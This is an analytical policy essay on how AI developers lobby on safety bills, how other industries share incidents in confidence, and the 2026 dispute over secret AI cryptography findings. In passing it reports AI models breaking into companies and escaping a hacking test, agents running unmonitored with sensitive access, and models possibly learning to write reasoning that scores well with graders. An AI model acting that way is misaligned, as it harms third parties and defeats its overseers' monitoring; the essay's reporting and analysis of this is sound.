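California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). State senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, replied that the company had not criticized a single provision. Google and Meta also raised objections, according to XM's *Anthropic says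 California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*. These objections suggest that most large developers did not expect the bill to protect them from competition.

Anthropic first offered to support California's SB 1047 if it was amended. Lawmakers adopted many of its suggestions, and the amended bill no longer let the state sue a developer over careless safety practices before a disaster happened. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

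Amodei later gave his own account of this episode, reported in 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report from December. He said he had personally drafted several alternative designs for the bill and telephoned the governor, because he expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral. The letters are consistent both with this account of trying to save the bill and with critics' view that the company weakened a bill that would have bound it.

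Anthropic would also have given up less than some other developers by supporting SB 1047. In its earlier letter, Anthropic described its safety policy as "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a model covered by the bill. A developer that already does what a law requires gives up little by supporting it, and may benefit when competitors have to do more to comply. The same applies to SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers that followed European or federal safety arrangements as complying with California's rules.

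The companies also differed over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation. That summer Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Amodei says Anthropic then promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country.

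This record made a leaked document from October 2026 more surprising. Anthropic had given a few congressional offices a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could remove duties that Anthropic had helped to create.

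Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, objected that evaluators would need no license and could compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that developers could pay for these checks as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

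Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft was a translation of published ideas and left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. Amodei took responsibility in December but said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. The draft may not have been a serious attempt, but a congressional aide who received it in September had no way to know that.

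Anthropic has supported binding rules more often than OpenAI has, though those rules often matched what it was already doing. The draft shows that Anthropic's private proposals can be weaker than its public warnings. OpenAI's leaders have more often warned about AI in general and then opposed particular bills. That may be changing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman responded favorably in September 2026 when Amodei proposed slowing AI development, but responding favorably to an essay is a much smaller commitment than supporting a bill.

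### Damaging findings and early warnings

A company that warns only to get a convenient law should prefer stories about AI in general, or about its rivals, to stories about its own mistakes. Anthropic's second account of its break-ins and its August 2026 risk report are both hard to explain as that kind of lobbying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists lapses that the company disclosed in the risk report. It had let agents run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run, and quite often exposed models' written reasoning to the grading process. The last is a problem because developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model graded on it may learn to write what scores well.

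Such admissions strengthen the case for regulating Anthropic in particular. OpenAI also published unflattering cases in September, but only after reporters revealed that it had stayed silent about the German wiki.

It also helps to know whether a company's leaders gave the same warnings before they had a market to protect. Altman and Amodei were both concerned about AI's dangers before they had products to sell. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. In 2023, when Anthropic was still a small company, he warned Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years (Future of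 Life Institute, 2025).

Altman and Amodei changed what they asked governments to do more than they changed their warnings. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, but by May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Amodei moved in the other direction. Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for modest measures such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports. Amodei (2026) explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these "felt like all that was possible" while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. By September 2026 he wanted to slow the whole field.

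Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The change could have come from the alarming events of that summer or from Anthropic's new position. Both happened at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

Anthropic's warnings have had some effect on policy, though less than the theory of regulatory capture implies. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, recommended similar steps. But in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside the company.

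### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized both this statement and the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

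The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), gave more details. According to the summary in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

The charge about investors extends the older complaint that Anthropic's warnings also serve as advertising. But a company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about its risks as well as its advantages. The February change is harder to excuse, because a promise to pause even if competitors didn't was a sign of care that could put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic could answer that pausing by itself would only let a less careful developer take the lead, which is also its argument for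 rules that bind everyone.

Some of the signatories have commercial interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival developer xAI. Others are safety researchers or academics with no obvious stake in the market. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside people who want it stopped. This is the kind of mixed coalition Yandle described. Mixed motives don't make the signatories' charges or Anthropic's warnings false.

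Amodei's November essay addresses the main charge, although he doesn't present it as a reply to the coalition. He concedes that being the leading company speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this. But he argues that a leading company can do more to move others toward safer practices, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes binding rules, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

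Whether such rules would favor Anthropic depends on how lawmakers write them. If every developer had to work at half speed, a company six months ahead would be a year ahead, since its rivals would need twice as long to reach the same point. If lawmakers instead set a limit on models' capabilities, the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. Anthropic would therefore give up more by supporting a capability limit. Amodei has so far offered only what he calls "an early outline".

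## Sharing incidents in confidence among competitors

A developer that finds a dangerous fault can warn other developers without telling the public. The warning reaches the people best placed to use it, who train similar models and hire the same contractors, and it harms the company less than a public admission would. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that company lawyers and press officers would approve sharing worrying research with other laboratories more readily than publishing it.

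The nuclear industry learned how much harm can result from having no channel for sharing incidents. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, wasn't damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the warning didn't reach the other plants. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor by the same designer, made that mistake at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted.

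### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The companies that run the plants own and fund it, and no law requires them to join.

INPO collects accounts of what goes wrong at each plant and writes up for all its members any problems that could occur at other plants. For the most serious problems, it adds recommendations that every plant has to carry out. INPO describes its collection of operating experience as the industry's largest.

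About every two years, INPO also sends a team of around twenty people to each plant for a couple of weeks. Some are INPO staff and others are peers from other companies' plants, so a shift supervisor from one utility may observe a shift supervisor at another. The team observes the control room, interviews workers and checks whether the plant has acted on earlier recommendations. It reports to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, who must respond with a plan that the next team will check.

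INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It shares the ratings with the other chief executives but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 study of INPO, the regulation scholar Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting where the institute's president showed the executives one another's ratings by name. An executive with a bad rating had to face peers who thought his plant might ruin them.

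INPO can also go over a chief executive's head to the board. By Rees's account, its inspectors had been unhappy for years with Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and within months the president resigned and the chairman retired early. INPO's pressure helped remove executives whom the NRC had left in place, but only after the NRC had shut their plant.

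Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums. The nuclear commentator Devanney argues that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, since it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes the utilities pay for each other's accidents, an arrangement Devanney calls a "suicide pact". If the cost of harm to the public exceeds one plant's own insurance, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, with a limit of just over $150 million per reactor.

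### Why the utilities cooperated

According to Rees, executives believed after Three Mile Island that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even the best-run utility had a strong interest in the safety of the worst-run one. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives a similar account of why the companies gave INPO the authority to pressure them. Later events suggest the executives were right to worry. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months, and by May 2012 Japan had none running.

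It helped that the utilities barely competed. Most had a regional monopoly and charged prices that state officials approved, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Ohio.

A little algebra shows how much competition matters. Let q be the chance that a serious accident at a rival brings down the whole industry, H what a company would lose if that happened, and G what it would gain from the rival's fleeing customers if it didn't. A warning that lowers the chance of the accident by r is then worth

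r × [qH − (1 − q)G]

to the company that gives it. Suppose, with invented figures, that H is $10 billion, the warning lowers the risk by two percentage points, and sharing it costs $20 million in staff time and legal risk. A utility with no customers to gain should share the warning if q is above 10%. A company that could pick up $3 billion of business from its rival should share it only if q is above about 31%.

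American reactors ran at under 60% of capacity in 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place, who works at INPO, calls the industry's improvement remarkable but mostly credits the utilities' own teams. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and experienced operators bought many of the weaker plants in the late 1990s, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

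The arrangement may be weakening as the industry changes. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are balking at joining. Unlike the utilities of 1979, these companies are competing to sell new reactor designs.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

INPO's worst embarrassment came in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. Workers repairing cracked nozzles on top of the reactor found a hole about the size of a football in its steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held back the coolant there, and it was never designed to bear the pressure.

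The plant had received warnings. The NRC had alerted every operator to this kind of corrosion in 1988. In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina, whose reactors had the same designer, found dangerous cracks in the same kind of nozzle, and the news spread through the industry. At Davis-Besse, rust had been clogging air filters for years while managers put off a proper cleaning and inspection of the lid. INPO's teams had visited the plant during those years and missed the problem.

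The regulator, the NRC, did little better. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but they let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had influenced that decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million over false statements to the NRC about the condition of the lid.

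INPO had built a system to share lessons between nuclear plants, and by 2001 Davis-Besse was receiving them. The plant didn't act on them, and visiting peers could easily miss what its own managers had avoided examining. An AI developer that hears about a rival's incident also has to search its own records, as Anthropic did in July 2026, and a confidential bulletin can't make it do so.

### Aviation's reports to NASA

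Airlines had a case similar to the 1977 warning. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood how low a controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names from each report before the FAA can see it. The FAA set it up this way because few pilots would confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

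People who file reports also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspend the license. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it doesn't apply to pilots found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities.

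People have filed more than two million reports. Filing is mostly voluntary, so the total can't show how often a problem occurs, but a single report can still reveal a confusing runway sign.

ASRS is less secretive than INPO. NASA removes names from the reports and puts many of them in a public database. This would be hard to copy for frontier AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so journalists could soon work out whose unreleased model had escaped from a hacking test in a given month.

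The immunity also protects an individual, not the airline. An engineer at an AI company who reports a near miss may have more to fear from her employer than from any regulator, and a government promise of leniency wouldn't protect her from her employer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and another kind of agency as one of the main decisions in designing an incident reporting system.

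### Sharing centers in cybersecurity

Companies that defend computer networks have shared warnings since a 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. A bank under attack sends its center technical traces, such as the internet address the attacker used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The center can remove the bank's name and pass the traces to other members, with labels showing how widely members may share them. The other members can then block the same attacker within hours.

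Sharing attackers' internet addresses works partly because the attackers threaten every member and an address reveals little about the victim's own mistakes. Members are less keen to explain how those mistakes let the attacker in. They can also receive warnings without giving any, and a system that relies on a few contributors is fragile. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped sharing.

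The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing center for AI. Seven months later, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own sharing center, had argued for using existing centers in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

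Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that AI systems had found, so that other people's software could be fixed before criminals attacked it. A developer reporting that its own model had broken into a company would be making a different kind of disclosure.

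### What AI developers have agreed to share

AI's closest counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information in confidence.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories that the agreement covers. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The second is threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as designing biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

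Recipients of shared information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, planning for incidents and improving safeguards. A company that learned of a new ability in a rival's model could therefore use that information to build a test for the ability, but not to develop a product.

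Outsiders know little about how much the members share. The full agreement isn't public, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) judged the details of implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no count of reports and no example of a member admitting to an incident.

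The best-documented use is against a common opponent. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were copying American models through distillation. Banks use their sharing center in a similar way. All three companies lose if the copying continues, and none has to admit a mistake to share information about it.

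The break-ins of 2026 were a harder test. According to the companies, the news spread through OpenAI's public announcement and through Irregular. Nothing in their accounts suggests that the Forum passed it on. The agreement may not have fitted the case well, because a contractor's open internet connection is neither a flaw in a model nor an outside threat. A model that uses the connection to break into a company does show a capability of concern, but someone would have had to think of reporting it as one.

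In its May brief, the Forum says that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reports do. It also asks governments not to design sharing systems that trigger legal reporting duties, because companies would then share less. That is reasonable for a jailbreak that nobody has used, but after a break-in at a company it could leave developers to decide among themselves whether to tell a regulator at all.

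### Whether AI companies are hostages too

An incident at one frontier developer only partly affects the others. A catastrophe that people blamed on AI in general could halt training everywhere, much as Germany closed reactors after Fukushima. But the incidents so far have mostly hurt the company responsible. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI, and OpenAI paused some of its own training. No law makes Anthropic pay when OpenAI's agents break into someone's servers, whereas the Price-Anderson Act can require US nuclear reactor operators to help pay for one another's accidents.

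They also compete far more directly than the utilities did. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its users promised to move to Anthropic. G in the formula is therefore large, and q must be large too for a selfish company to help its rivals. Rivals may also react to a warning by speeding up, as Ding describes, and keeping the warning from the public does nothing to prevent this if they still receive it.

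The Forum has made its most visible progress on jailbreaks and copying, perhaps because developers know that sharing information about these reveals little about who is ahead. Sharing a near miss in the training of an unreleased model would reveal more.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and courts may treat an exchange of prices or business plans as evidence of such an agreement. Sharing technical warnings is usually safe. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and the following year Congress passed a law that expressly exempts it from antitrust law. Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in the fall of 2025 before reviving it temporarily.

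AI incident reports can contain more sensitive material, such as what an unreleased model can do, how the company trained it and when it will go on sale. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, asked a House subcommittee in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given the government. The Forum said in its February update that its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, so the uncertainty hasn't stopped sharing altogether.

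The government has reason to be wary when competitors cooperate in the name of safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over a pact to share pollution-control technology, alleging that they had used it to make sure none of them installed the equipment before the others. The companies settled without admitting this. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, holding that competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition is unsafe.

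Developers can therefore tell each other about a fault at fairly low legal risk, and each can then decide for itself to delay a model. An agreement that all of them will delay is legally much riskier, even though a dangerous finding may warrant one.

### Who would enforce the sharing

INPO could be discreet because the NRC had the power to enforce safety. A utility that ignored its peers risked intervention by the NRC, which could close its plant, as Philadelphia Electric discovered. The two bodies also work closely together, and the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) names both as its preparers. No American agency licenses AI laboratories the way the NRC licenses reactors.

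OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a body with more authority than the Forum. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

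The companies modeled the Authority on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Stan reports that the AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but gave up on it when a draft executive order stalled inside the administration. Nobody has yet specified what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

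A rival proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations that includes Hugging Face and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect incidents and near misses in confidence, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a precedent.

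Members would have to warn affected organizations as soon as possible, report to the exchange within four business days and, when appropriate, publish a preliminary account within 30 days (Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026)). They would also have to preserve records of what the agent did, which Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares to an aircraft's flight recorder. A company would have to report even if it thought its model was in a simulation, a rule that would cover the break-ins in Irregular's tests.

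Under those deadlines, Anthropic would have had until July 30, the day it published its account, to report confidentially. Google, which heard from Irregular at the end of July, would have had until about the end of August to publish, nearly three weeks before it confirmed its case. But the draft makes publication subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and Google thought its case needed no public announcement. SAFE also offers companies no formal legal protection for what they reveal, and Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

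### What the public doesn't hear

Confidential sharing can keep the public from learning the facts it would use to judge the companies. In Irregular's case, a common body could have produced a single, fuller account much sooner than the four developers did with their separate disclosures. But if the four had agreed that telling one another was enough, the fault would still have been repaired, and the public might never have learned that four companies had lost control of their models.

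INPO has faced this objection for decades. A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, filed a Freedom of Information Act request asking the NRC for INPO's reports on nuclear events. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. Two members of Congress also had concerns, and at their request GAO (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, examined the NRC's relationship with INPO. They thought INPO's evaluations could be a useful supplement to the NRC's own work if the NRC used them properly.

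INPO's defenders reply that a plant would tell its peers much less if its neighbors and their lawyers could read what it said. That is plausible, and the public loses less than it might seem. People who live near a reactor can't see its INPO rating, but they can read the NRC's own inspection reports, and the law requires plants to report serious events.

The same reply is weaker for AI. California and the European Union require reports of some serious incidents, but no public inspector regularly examines what happens inside the labs, so a confidential account might be the only one that leaves the company. That account also might not reach those in danger. A warning sent only to the Forum's six members in the summer of 2026 would not have reached Hugging Face or the people who ran the German wiki.

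## Secrecy for national security

A developer that warns its rivals in confidence can still publish later. But if a finding could help an enemy, a government may not want anyone to publish it, perhaps for years.

### Why some methods should stay secret

When security researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they usually tell the maker and give it about 90 days to release a fix before they publish. A weakness in the encryption that banks, phones and armies use would take years to fix, because that encryption is built into cars, bank cards, satellites and international standards. If a developer's model found such a weakness and the developer published the method, a skilled attacker could start using it within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found weaknesses like this in 2026 and had more warning than almost anyone, don't expect to finish upgrading their own systems until the first half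 of 2027.

A code-breaking method can do harm long after everyone has upgraded their encryption. Spies copy encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption can't protect the copies they already have. Most software flaws, by contrast, matter much less once they're fixed.

IBM kept a powerful new way to attack ciphers secret for about twenty years. Its researchers discovered the method in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US government's standard. They strengthened their design against it and, after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, told nobody else. Two academics published the same method around 1990 and found that IBM's cipher resisted it unusually well. The secrecy had protected people who used that cipher, but designers elsewhere had kept producing ciphers that the method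 could break.

Secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. In the early 1970s, British government mathematicians invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a password. They kept it secret, but American academics reinvented and published it within a few years.

A government can also tell people to change their encryption without saying what is wrong with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hostile laboratory has a 3% chance each month of finding the weakness, and that an upgrade takes 36 months without a warning and 18 months with one. The warning reduces the chance that the laboratory succeeds before the upgrade is finished from 67% to 42%. But the laboratory also learns from the warning that there is a weakness to find. If that raises its monthly chance to 6%, its overall chance returns to 67%, the same as with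 no warning.

### The cryptography dispute of 2026

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published its first major findings about encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of today's schemes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering it as a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic also described a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

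Nobody was using HAWK or the weakened AES to protect real data, so publishing gave attackers nothing to break into. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Publication also let others check the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) pointed out that anyone could run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys, though the AES result was harder to verify. Green also wrote that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

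AI developers privately told the US government that their models might become able to break encryption already in use, and this stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the conversations with the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

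The New York Times revealed on December 3 that the NSA had then asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

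On December 2, the day before the Times story, the NSA and two other federal offices made part of the secret public by announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the offices said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades. Eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade. The NSA didn't specify which systems were affected, and a cryptographer interviewed by Paoletto (2026) in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning "quite rare".

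The vagueness did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. According to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Some people confused the secret discoveries with a theoretical attack on newer encryption that Anthropic had published on November 30. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST had said very little and that academic cryptographers were mostly silent. He understood that those who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

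Outsiders still worked out a good deal. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and couldn't give all the details, but told readers to assume that the two most common kinds of public-key encryption were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the official advice that the attack didn't need a quantum computer, and worked out which algorithms were probably weakest. A hostile laboratory could have done the same, so the warning probably raised its chance of finding the attack somewhat.

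On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies had since worked closely with the government to decide "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The statement didn't mention a pause, but it cited the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued the day before that research should not slow down.

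*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness, but objects to slowing the search for weaknesses. People trust an encryption scheme because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so if friendly researchers stop trying, the flaws remain for somebody else to find. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

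A pause can still be useful if the main danger is theft, because a spy can't steal a discovery the company hasn't made. It does much less to stop others from making the discovery independently. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and one estimate in the Reuters story put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, far less time than it takes to upgrade the world's encryption.

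Altman supported government control more than OpenAI's joint statement with Anthropic did. He said on a podcast that in this case the government should decide "who sees what when". Reuters reported that the NSA was by then considering permanent rules, including security clearances for sensitive work on encryption and a first look at significant findings. It wasn't clear whether the rules would be legally binding. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

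### When the government can order silence

The government may not have had the power to order the pause it requested. Classification, the formal restriction of information on national-security grounds, mainly covers the government's own secrets. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology and weaknesses in infrastructure that matters to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

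If a company's model, run on the company's own computers and at its expense, finds a weakness, the finding normally fails the ownership requirement. Under the federal rules for contractors with security clearances, the government can classify something a contractor developed independently only if the work draws on classified information the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. An agency that hears about a finding from Anthropic can therefore classify its own analysis, but that doesn't allow it to classify Anthropic's original notes.

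That limit weakens when a company and an agency work together. If the NSA gives a company's researchers classified information, it can classify later results that draw on it. The small coordinated team that the NSA reportedly wanted could make future findings classifiable in this way, even though the first ones were not. A criminal law also prohibits publishing classified information about codes. It applies to private citizens as well as officials, but using it against a company for publishing its own mathematics would be new.

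The Atomic Energy Act treats information about designing nuclear weapons or making their explosive material as "restricted data", no matter who produced it, until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". If a model worked out an important part of a bomb design during a safety test, the output could be restricted data before any official knew about it.

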